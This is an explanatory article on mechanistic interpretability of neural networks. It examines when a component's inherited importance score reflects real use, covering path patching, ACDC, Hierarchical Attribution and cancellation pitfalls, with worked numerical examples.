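# Inherited importance in neural network interpretability: when a part's score reflects its use and when it reflects only its context

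## What does it mean for a part to inherit importance?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, using the numbers inside them. Much of the work consists of scoring components, such as a word of the prompt or an internal unit, by how much they had to do with a particular output. Many methods first score something larger, which contains the component or which the component feeds, and then pass some of that score down. A word gets credit because its phrase mattered, or an early unit gets credit because a later unit that it feeds mattered. Importance assigned this way is inherited. The credit is fair when the network actually uses the component to build the larger thing, but sometimes the component gets credit only because of its context.

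### Activations, latents and dictionaries

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. The value that a component takes on a given input is its *activation*. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each word or word fragment (a *token*) has its own running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Attention heads move information from one token to another, while blocks known as multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at a single token. Both read from the stream and add their results back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

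$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here h₀ is the input's initial encoding, and the other terms are the outputs that heads and MLPs have added so far. Because the stream is a sum, one can ask how much each term contributed.

Individual numbers in these lists rarely have one meaning. A *feature* is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. To separate these features, researchers train a *dictionary*, a large set of learned units called *latents*, only a few of which are active at a time. Each latent has a *decoder direction*, a list of numbers that is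 multiplied by the latent's activation to give its contribution.

The best-known dictionary is the *sparse autoencoder*. It rewrites an activation x as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i, vᵢ its decoder direction, b a constant and ε whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training rewards a small ε and few active latents. A *transcoder* has a similar design but reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its latents stand in for the MLP's computation as well as describing its result.

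Researchers use the word "feature" differently. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, call the learned units themselves "features". It is safer to keep "feature" and "latent" distinct, since nobody has a list of a trained network's true features to check the latents against. Shi and colleagues add that even when a verbal description fits a feature well, the network may never use that feature.

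### Measuring an effect and estimating one

The most direct way to score a component is to change it and run the network again. *Ablation* replaces its activation with zero or an average. *Patching* replaces it with the value the component takes on a second input, the *counterfactual input*. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", where the output of interest is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". To score one neuron, they run the network on "The teacher", give that neuron the value it has on "The teachers", and record how much the output changes. The change in output is the component's *measured effect*. Marks and colleagues subtract the old output from the new one. Barez and colleagues subtract the new output from the old one, so a component that raises the output scores positive. The worked example below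 follows the second convention.

Each measurement requires a separate run of the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and a dictionary can have many thousands of latents. Researchers therefore often use an *attribution*, an estimate of the contribution. The simplest attribution multiplies a component's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. With a counterfactual input, the difference between the component's activations on the original and counterfactual inputs replaces the activation. Two forward runs and one backward pass then give an estimate for every component at once. The estimate is exact if the output is a linear function of the component, but otherwise it can be off by a lot.

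It also matters which intervention the estimate is meant to predict. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested this on a model of the fruit fly's visual system small enough to measure all 604 of its classes of connection. Dhawan replaced the signal of each class in turn with an average taken from other movies. An attribution that assumed this replacement ranked the classes much as the measurements did, with a rank correlation of 0.872. An attribution that assumed replacement by zero had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the same measurements, though it separated important classes from the rest nearly as well (0.933 against 0.970, where 1 is perfect).

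High-scoring components usually end up in a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the explanation of some behaviour. Circuits are usually tested for *faithfulness*, which is how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the fully ablated network and 1 is the intact one. Using latents and reconstruction errors as nodes, they needed about 100 nodes to pass 0.5 in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and about 500 in the larger Gemma-2-2B. With neurons as nodes, they needed around 1,500 and 50,000 respectively.

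### Three kinds of containment

The *part* is the component under examination, and the *enclosing unit* is the larger structure from which it may inherit importance. "Larger" can mean three things.

In a *computation graph*, the enclosing unit is a later node that the part feeds. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, arrange latents so that each downstream activation is a weighted sum of upstream ones, with negative totals set to zero. An upstream latent's share is its activation times the connecting weight. An older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes scores backward in a similar way. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this to current in an electrical circuit, because all the relevance that enters a neuron flows out to the layer below, divided according to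 what each lower neuron contributed.

Ameisen and colleagues give a good example of a whole made from parts. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their model completes the acronym with "DAG". Latents for the words Digital, Analytics and Group feed latents that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and those feed a "say DAG" latent. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) shows similar structure in image networks, with graphs in which concepts from lower layers make up higher ones such as "animal in dry grassland".

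These shares can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, Ge and colleagues examined a latent that is active inside square brackets. On text of the form "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an upstream latent for the opening bracket supplied 104.1% of this latent's activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". A share can exceed 100% because a closing-bracket latent subtracts from the activation, and the share is largest at "3" because it comes right after a closing bracket.

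With *input groups*, the enclosing unit is a set of inputs, typically a phrase. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, merge words into ever longer phrases and score each one. In their example, "very good" scores as strongly positive and "not very good" as negative. A simple way to measure a group's effect is occlusion, which sets the whole group to a reference value and records the fall in the prediction. The group might also be a document that a search tool has put into a prompt. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) scores such a group by the information it adds about the output, given the rest of the context, and proves that the group's score is at least as large as that of any member. This only sets an upper limit on the members' scores, so a passage with a high score can still contain many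 tokens that add nothing. The limit does not hold for scores with a sign, since "very good" scores higher than "not very good", the phrase that contains it.

In *dictionaries*, the enclosing unit is a more general latent. For example, a latent for the word "short" is a special case of a latent for words that start with S. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compares this relation to inheritance in object-oriented programming, where a specialised class has all the properties of the general one. Earlier work looked for such pairs by checking that the specific latent is active only when the general one is, but Cao and colleagues found that unrelated pairs also pass this test. A specific latent can come to inherit a score through splitting, where a larger dictionary has several narrow latents in place of a smaller dictionary's single broad one.

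This third kind differs from the computation graph because, in a standard sparse autoencoder, both latents take the same activation as input and neither feeds the other. One latent contains the other in meaning, but whether the network computes general features from specific ones is unknown until someone tests it.

The difference is easy to miss because several of these settings use "parent" in conflicting senses. In the causal models of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, a variable takes its value from its parents, so parents are upstream. In relevance propagation as described in *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, a node receives relevance from parents in the layer above, so parents are downstream. Cao and colleagues use "parent" for the more general concept. From here on, *upstream* and *downstream* mean earlier and later in the computation. A *parent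 latent* is a general latent, and a *child latent* is a more specific one whose concept implies the parent's. Phrases are treated as groups and words as their members.

An *inherited score* is any score for a part that a method computes wholly or partly from the score of its enclosing unit. *Compositional use* means that the network computes the enclosing unit from the part, and the output depends on the part through that unit. Both conditions are necessary because a part may feed a unit that does not affect the output, or may be semantically part of an important unit that the network computes from something else.

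### A worked example

In a simple example, a unit h adds three parts, h = a + b + c, and the output is 2h. On an input where a = 6, b = 3 and c = 0, h is 9 and the output is 18. Setting h to zero lowers the output by 18, so the score of h is 18. There are several ways to derive scores for the parts from this score.

| Rule | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part gets the whole score of h | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
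| Each part gets an equal share | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Measured effect of setting the part to zero | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 |

The first rule assigns scores that add up to three times the actual total. It gives a, b and c the same full score, although a contributes twice as much as b and c contributes nothing.

Equal shares add up to the correct total, but that is weak evidence that any single part's score is right. They satisfy *completeness*, a requirement from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that attributions sum to the difference between the output on the input and the output on a baseline, which is zero in this example. Here, a's score is half what it should be, c's is 6 too high, and b's is right only by luck.

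Measured effects are correct for all three, within limits. For example, c's effect of zero is specific to this input and this replacement. c was inactive on this input, but it has the same connection to h as a does. If c were 4 on a counterfactual input, patching that value in would raise the output from 18 to 26.

Inheritance can still give correct scores. Relevance propagation divides the 18 in proportion to what each part put into h, so the parts receive 12, 6 and 0, exactly their measured effects. Activation times gradient gives the same numbers, since the gradient is 2 for every part. The rules agree because the example is linear and the proportions come from the actual computation.

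If b is instead −6, the parts cancel, so h and the output are both 0. Setting h to zero changes nothing, so its score is 0, and both the whole-score rule and the equal-share rule give every part a score of 0. A proportional share would require division by zero. Yet removing a changes the output from 0 to −12, and removing b changes it from 0 to +12. Completeness doesn't rule out the zero scores, because 0 and 0 sum to the required zero, just as 12 and −12 do.

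An inherited score can therefore give credit to a part that does nothing, like c in the table, or give no credit to a part that matters, like a when b cancels it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, lists an axiom against each error. The first requires that an input score zero if the function does not depend on it. The second requires that if the input differs from the baseline in only one place and the output changes, that place have a nonzero score. A method could obey both axioms and still get c and a wrong, because the output here does depend on c, whose value happens to be zero, and in the cancelling case two parts differ from the baseline at once.

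## How can one measure what a part does through a larger structure?

Patching a component measures its total effect on the output through all routes. A part has compositional use only if it affects the output through the enclosing unit. *Path patching* tests this directly by giving the part's counterfactual value to the enclosing unit alone, while everything else that takes the part's output as input still receives the original value. If the output changes, the unit depends on the part and the output depends on the unit.

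### From one attention head to another

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured the model's raw score for "Mary" minus that for "John", a *logit difference* that averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. Their counterfactual inputs had the same sentence pattern with three unrelated names.

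An attention head has three inputs. It compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token so far, and the better the match, the more the head attends to that token. It then adds up the tokens' *values*, weighted by attention, and writes the result to the residual stream. An earlier head can influence a later one through any of these inputs, and path patching can test each separately. To find the effect of a sender head through one input of a receiver head, Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

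1. Run the counterfactual sentence and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence and store the same outputs.
3. Run the original sentence with the sender set to its counterfactual output and every other head held at its original output. Store the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the original sentence again, give the receiver that stored input, and let everything after it compute normally.

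The resulting change in the logit difference is the sender's effect through the receiver. Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks any route that passes through a third head.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They first took the output as the receiver and found that patching any of three late heads caused a large drop. They called these heads Name Movers because they attend to "Mary" and copy the name. Next they took the Name Movers' queries as the receiver and found four earlier heads with a large effect. Patching all four along this route made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". None of the four had a large direct effect on the output. They matter because they control where the Name Movers attend, which is a clear case of compositional use.

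### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths in any network. They write the network as a graph in which nodes are functions and edges carry values. Their running example has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to what it read:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

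The sum f₀(x) + x goes both into f₁ and straight to the output, so changing it would disturb both routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy every piece of the graph that has more than one reader, until each path from input to output has its own copy of the input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four places hold the same value, this is the original network. To test whether f₀ acts through f₁, one changes only x₃.

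Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. Let the original input be 1 and the counterfactual input be 0. The original output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12.

| Copy set to 0 | Path | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | input → output | 11 | 1 |
| x₁ | input → f₀ → output | 10 | 2 |
| x₂ | input → f₁ → output | 7 | 5 |
| x₃ | input → f₀ → f₁ → output | 4 | 8 |
| all four | every path | 0 | 12 |

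Ordinary patching of f₀ changes x₁ and x₃ together and lowers the output by 10. Path patching shows that 8 of the 10 passes through f₁ and 2 goes straight to the output.

In this framework, a hypothesis is a list of paths that matter, the "important" ones. To test it, one feeds the original input x_r to those paths and the counterfactual input x_c to all others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. With G_H for the network run in this way and δ for some measure of difference between outputs, the *average unexplained effect* is

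$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\delta(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c))\,]$$

The *average total effect*, or ATE, is the same quantity when every path gets the counterfactual input. The *proportion explained* is 1 − AUE/ATE. In the example, the hypothesis that every path except x₃ matters leaves 8 of 12 unexplained, so it explains 33%. The proportion is negative when the partly altered network is further from the original than the fully altered one. It is always 100% if the hypothesis lists every path, so a high score is informative only when the list is short.

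The underlying idea comes from causal statistics. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a contraceptive pill that might cause thrombosis directly but also prevent some cases by preventing pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. Holding pregnancy fixed isolates the direct effect. The indirect effect can't be isolated this way, because the direct link has no variable to hold fixed. Pearl instead changes the inputs to each function, so that inputs along the selected paths respond to the new value of the cause and all others stay as they were under the reference value. The resulting change in the outcome is the *path-specific effect*.

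Path patching computes this quantity for the paths that the hypothesis leaves out, so the predicted value is zero. Measuring it in patients would require observing the same person both with and without the treatment, but one can run a network again.

### A test on induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to *induction*, the continuation of a pattern from earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model that can do this predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, a *previous-token head* marks each token with the token before it, so "athan" carries a mark for "N". A later *induction head* uses the current "N" as its query, finds the key with that mark, and copies "athan".

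They tested this on a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLPs. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web documents held out from training. From the attention patterns, they identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They measured the absolute change in *loss*, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. When they used a random document as the counterfactual input for all paths through the two induction heads, the loss changed by 0.702 per token on average. They took this as the baseline, so a hypothesis that explains 0% is no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

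The standard explanation implies a separate hypothesis for each input of the induction heads. The value should depend only on the token that the head copies, and the query only on the current token, both read directly from the residual stream. The key should depend only on the previous-token head.

| Input of the induction heads | Initial hypothesis | Positional hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
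| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The positional hypotheses are based on the observation that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own token. Their outputs therefore also carry information about that token, and an induction head could learn to read it from there. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the paths that run from the relevant token through each of the eight first-layer heads. This greatly improved the hypotheses for values and queries, but hardly improved the one for keys, which now also left out all tokens before the previous one.

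Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that earlier tokens matter to the key, and allowed keys and queries to depend on the last three tokens. The combined hypothesis then explained 55.2%. To find what was still missing, they looked at individual tokens where the altered model did worse than the original. Many were names that had appeared before, such as "Newport". One of the two induction heads seemed to promote repeating certain earlier tokens whatever came before them, which they call "parroting". Adding the paths for this raised the proportion explained to 73.5%.

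The previous-token head therefore contributes to induction in this model, but it accounts for only about half of the effect that passes through the keys. A method that passed all of the keys' importance back to that head would have credited it with what other first-layer heads do.

### Why path scores do not add up

The three initial hypotheses together explain only 28.2%, less than any one of them, because the combined test alters more inputs than the individual tests do. The value test, for example, changes paths into the value but leaves the query and the key with all their original inputs. The combined test alters all three at once, which makes it the most demanding of the four. The combined hypothesis is described as the union of the three hypotheses' important paths, and a longer list of important paths should otherwise explain more.

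*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes its single tests in just this way. It reports a similar experiment, apparently on the same model, with results of 90% for values, 51% for queries, 79% for keys and 35% for all three together. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, because this experiment used a different measure and only tokens after which induction tends to help.

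Adding up the separate failures doesn't predict the combined one either. Tested separately, the initial hypotheses leave 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% of the total effect unexplained, which adds up to 133.9%, but the combined test leaves 71.8% unexplained. For the positional hypotheses, the sum is 85.4% and the combined test leaves 51.4%. One plausible reason is that an attention head's inputs interact. If a wrong query makes the head attend to the wrong token, a wrong value does little further damage.

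The same thing happens in the numerical example. Replacing x₂ alone lowers the output by 5 and replacing x₃ alone lowers it by 8, but replacing both lowers it by 9, because f₁ squares their combined contribution. The four single-path changes in the table add up to 16, but the total effect is 12.

Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from the new value back to the old. In a linear system, reversing the change only flips the sign, so direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In a nonlinear system they generally don't. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) writes the difference as a separate term:

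$$\text{total} = \text{pure indirect} + \text{pure direct} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction term also explains why patching can give two different results for the same component. *Noising* puts a counterfactual value into a run on the original input, while *denoising* puts an original value into a run on the counterfactual input. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that denoising measures only the pure indirect effect, while noising measures that effect plus the interaction. In the example, noising the path through f₀ and f₁ lowers the output from 12 to 4, an effect of 8. Denoising it raises the output from 0 to 4, an effect of 4. Both measurements are correct, but a report of the path's effect is incomplete unless it states the direction of patching.

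Effects sometimes add up fairly well. Wang and colleagues found that the four heads behind the Name Movers' queries carry two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. To learn whether the signals' effects add, they had to remove or reverse them in various combinations. A sum of two terms predicted the resulting logit difference with a mean error of 7% of its normal value.

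### What the result depends on

A path-patching score describes the difference between two inputs, so it misses anything they have in common. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where GPT-2 tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N. When they replaced a head's activation with its activation on a prompt containing a different number, the chance that GPT-2 continued with a number stayed close to its normal 88.1%. When they instead used activations from a run on input corrupted with random noise, replacing one head's activation reduced the chance to 82.5%, and replacing those of all heads reduced it to 26.9%. They suggest that some heads detect the presence of any number before the hyphen. Swapping one number for another can't reveal this, because both prompts contain a number.

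A narrow counterfactual helps when the question is narrow. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses path patching between pairs of heads, with corrupted prompts that change a fact or a rule but keep the original format and length. Wang and colleagues' three unrelated names similarly preserve the grammar, so heads that respond only to grammar should score near zero. The contrast can be much broader in image networks. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), for example, patches paths with values from a black image.

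Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that when several paths are supposed to be unimportant, they should all get the same counterfactual input. If three nodes compute the same thing and a later node averages them, a single counterfactual input gives an average that the network could really produce, while three different inputs give a mixture that might not occur on any real input. Sharing one input also lets opposing paths cancel. If f₀(x) is close to −x, the path through f₀ and the path around it each have a large effect alone but almost none together, so a set of paths can be unimportant even when the individual paths in it are not.

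The granularity of the graph limits which claims one can test. In a graph whose nodes are whole attention layers, no path corresponds to a single head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the graph to split layers into heads and inputs into individual tokens. Whether a path counts as direct also depends on the graph. Wang and colleagues count a path from one head to another as direct even if it passes through MLPs, as long as it passes through no third head.

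"Path patching" can refer to different levels of detail. Barez and colleagues use the term for replacing the signal on a single edge between two components. The change spreads from the second component along every later route, so the score reflects all paths that share the edge.

Checks of a finished circuit have the same problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with ACDC, an automated search that patches one edge at a time. One test of the circuits preserved only the edges the search had selected. Another preserved every outgoing edge of any component that was the source of a selected edge, and it gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher. A component can thus appear to act through a particular unit when the test has left all its other connections open.

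Averaging can hide errors too. If a patched network's loss is 3 too high on one input and 3 too low on another, the average loss is unchanged even though the network behaves differently on both inputs. In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing, a more general form of path patching, on small computations whose workings they knew, and found false hypotheses that passed for this reason. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid the problem in the induction experiment by taking the absolute difference on each token before averaging. They point out that Wang and colleagues' measure of how well their circuit matches the model can still hide errors this way, because it is a difference between two averages.

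But cancellation can be useful. A researcher studying how a model compares the sizes of animals might ask each question with both "bigger" and "smaller". A general preference for common words then helps on one version and hurts on the other, so its effect cancels in the average. This is an error only if the researcher wants to explain that preference.

### Scoring whole paths

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, tried to make whole paths the unit of the search. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, scores a complete path from the input to the output without changing any other path. It does this by passing a change, Δ, from node to node. For removal, the change starts as minus the first node's output. For counterfactual replacement, it starts as the node's counterfactual output minus its original output. At each later node b, with normal input x_b, the new change is

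$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

where a is the node before it on the path. In the numerical example, removing the input's contribution along the path through f₀ and f₁ starts with a change of −1. The change becomes −2 after f₀ and −8 after f₁, the same effect that path patching gave. Only the nodes on the path have to run again, so a single score is cheap.

The main difficulty is that the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. Brunello and colleagues therefore start at the output and extend a path backward only while its score stays above a threshold. On the task with Mary and John, their circuits contained 97.5% of the components in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but only 47.6% of its edges.

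They also entered the method in a shared task based on the *MIB* benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe its two measures, both of which combine faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) rewards circuits that favour the right answer, so higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. Brunello and colleagues report these results for the Mary-and-John task:

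| Method | GPT-2 Small, CPR | GPT-2 Small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Whole paths, removal | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Whole paths, counterfactual | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Single edges, counterfactual | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |

On GPT-2 Small, counterfactual replacement did far better than removal. Brunello and colleagues had expected this, since the benchmark itself uses counterfactual inputs to test circuits. But patching single edges did just as well, so isolating each path brought no visible gain on these measures. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, both versions of the method did poorly. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges. With a lower threshold, the search would find more, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and they consider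 the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

The comparison also doesn't quite test path scores, because the benchmark accepts scores only for components and edges. Brunello and colleagues therefore scored each edge by adding up the full scores of all the paths that contained it. Because edges inherited their scores from paths, an edge on many paths could rank highly even if patching that edge alone would have had a smaller effect.

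## What changes when a search follows only important nodes?

To save computation, most searches for circuits start at the output and move upstream only from nodes they have already found important. This also changes the scores, because an upstream node's score then includes only its effects through those important nodes.

### Searching backward by patching

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the early form of this search, ACDC. It automates what researchers had been doing by hand. The user supplies a set of prompts, counterfactual inputs, a graph of the model's components and a threshold τ. The circuit H starts as the whole graph G, and the search then shrinks it:

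1. Sort the nodes from output to input, and begin at the output.
2. Take one edge into the current node and give it the value it has on the counterfactual input.
3. Measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the full model's. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently, so that it carries the counterfactual value from then on. Otherwise restore it.
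5. After testing every edge into this node, move to the next node upstream.

The condition for removing an edge is therefore

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

A node that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output. Patching its incoming edges changes nothing, so the search removes those too. In effect, the search explores only the inputs to the nodes it has kept.

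The parts ACDC keeps are often the right ones. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this behaviour, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the Mary-and-John task, one run kept nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The 17 heads it left out are harder to interpret.

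### Stopping the gradient early

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Ge and colleagues proposed a method, Hierarchical Attribution, that needs one forward and one backward pass. It works on their graph of latents, in which transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention patterns stay fixed at the values they had on the prompt. The activation of a latent u is then

$$a_u = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{v} k_{v,u}\, a_v\Big)$$

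where k is the weight of the edge from v to u, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. Ge and colleagues first discard the dictionaries' reconstruction errors, because nobody can interpret them. They then score each latent v for an output t by activation times gradient:

$$\text{attr}_{v,t} = a_v \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

The standard procedure computes these scores for all nodes, then drops those below τ. Hierarchical Attribution drops nodes during the backward pass. It works backward from the output, computing each node's gradient as the sum of the gradients of the nodes it feeds, each multiplied by its edge weight. If a node's gradient times its activation is below τ, the method sets that gradient to zero, so nodes further upstream receive no credit through that node. The circuit consists of the nodes whose gradients were not set to zero.

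Ge and colleagues argue that credit passing through excluded nodes should not count, because the final circuit does not contain those nodes.

They also prove a theorem that makes circuits easy to evaluate. A *leaf* is a node that no other node feeds, such as a latent of the word embedding. The theorem states that the leaves' scores add up to the output's activation:

$$a_t = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{leaves}} \text{attr}_{v,t}$$

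The proof relies on ReLU leaving positive totals unchanged, so each active node equals the weighted sum of its inputs. One can then replace each input with its own weighted sum, and continue until only leaves remain. Ge and colleagues also apply the theorem to subgraphs, so the leaf scores after pruning add up to the amount of the output that the circuit accounts for. Calculating this amount requires no further run of the model, so it avoids the self-repair that ablation can trigger.

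The sum of the leaf scores matches the result of rerunning the circuit only if the same latents stay active. Suppose a latent receives 3 from one node and −2 from another, and the circuit leaves out the first node. The leaf scores still include the −2, but in a rerun the latent's input would be −2, so ReLU would output 0.

Ge and colleagues compared the two procedures on 20 Mary-and-John prompts at 30 thresholds, plotting how much of the output each circuit recovered against its number of nodes. Hierarchical Attribution consistently did better than pruning after the pass. However, the comparison covers one task on one small model, and the measure probably favours the method. If Ge and colleagues computed recovery from the leaf scores, as their theorem allows, it counts only credit that passes through nodes in the circuit, the same rule Hierarchical Attribution used to choose those nodes.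 The comparison is good evidence that the method finds compact circuits that account for much of the output, but much weaker evidence that the latents left out do nothing in the model.

### When the rule drops a part that matters

Suppose that two nodes, v and w, both feed M1 and M2, and that the output is M1 + M2. The contributions are:

| | Through M1 | Through M2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
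| w | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Score of M1 or M2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, pruning after the backward pass keeps M2 and v. Hierarchical Attribution reaches M1 first and stops the gradient there because M1 scores only 0.2. The score for v then includes only the 0.4 it contributes through M2, so v is removed too, and the resulting circuit contains M2 but nothing that feeds into it.

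Yet v matters to the output. Setting v to zero changes M1's total to −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0, and lowers M2 to 0.3, so the output falls from 0.9 to 0.3. This measured effect of 0.6 is smaller than v's attribution of 1.0 but still above the threshold.

The argument that credit through excluded nodes should not count therefore holds for the circuit but not for the full model. Once M1 is removed, removing v as well lowers the output by 0.4. Pruning after the pass has the opposite problem. It gives v a score of 1.0, which is too high for the circuit because v contributes only 0.4 there.

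The same thing can happen when a search measures effects directly. Suppose ACDC runs on this example with zero as the replacement value and the distance from the original output as its measure. It removes the edge from M1 to the output, which adds 0.2 to the distance, and keeps the edge from M2, whose removal would add 0.7. It then removes v's edge into M2, which adds 0.4, and w's, which adds 0.3. Each removal adds less than 0.5, but together they eliminate the entire output of 0.9.

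A lower threshold would bring v back, but it can also introduce a different error:

| Threshold | Hierarchical Attribution keeps | Pruning after the pass keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | M2 | M2, v |
| 0.35 | M2, v | M2, v |
| 0.25 | M2, v, w | M2, v |
| 0.15 | M1, M2, v | M1, M2, v |

At a threshold of 0.25, w enters the circuit with a score of 0.3, even though removing w from the model would raise the output to 1.0. The score leaves out w's negative contribution because that runs through M1, which the search has dropped. At 0.15, M1 comes back and w drops out again. So lowering the threshold can remove nodes as well as add them, and a node's presence at one threshold is weak evidence that it helps the output.

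A search can miss an important node even when its effects don't cancel. If a node adds 0.1 through each of ten downstream nodes, and each of those scores 0.1, none of them passes a threshold of 0.5. The search follows none of them, so the node gets no credit even though its total is 1.0.

The rule does help when a node can reach the output only through nodes that the circuit excludes. Pruning after the pass can keep such a node even though it has no path to the output within the circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports a similar problem with taking the highest-scoring edges, which often leaves nodes with nothing upstream or nothing downstream. Stopping the gradient is also harmless when a node scores low because its gradient is near zero, since little credit would have passed through it. It does damage when the node has a sizeable gradient and a small activation, because large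 contributions to the node may have cancelled.

Strong routes do cancel in trained networks. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* examines a neuron in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The neuron is strongly active on images of a 3 but contributes little to the score for "3". Its 16,384 routes to that score are about as strong as its routes to "8" and "9", where its net effects are large, but the positive and negative routes to "3" cancel. They cancel downstream of the neuron, so its gradient is small and a full backward pass would lose little by stopping there. But if a search has already dropped the nodes on either the positive or the negative routes, the neuron will appear to have a large effect, as w did.

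### Nodes that lower the output

Ge and colleagues' pseudocode drops a node if

$$a_v \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v} < \tau, \qquad \tau > 0$$

This test uses a latent's signed score, not its absolute value. A latent that lowers the output has a negative score, so the method removes it at every threshold, however strong its effect. One example is the closing-bracket latent, which suppresses the in-bracket latent. Hierarchical Attribution could not have kept it for that effect, and Ge and colleagues found it with a separate analysis of direct contributions.

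The loss extends to anything that acts through inhibitory nodes. Suppose the output is 5 − n, where n = ReLU(3 − s) and s is 2. Then n is 1 and the output is 4. Removing s would raise n to 3 and lower the output to 2, so s supports the output by reducing n. The score of s is +2, but its only route to the output is through n, whose score is −1. Hierarchical Attribution drops n and then gives s a score of zero. With any threshold up to 2, pruning after the pass would keep s but still drop n, which is needed to understand what s does.

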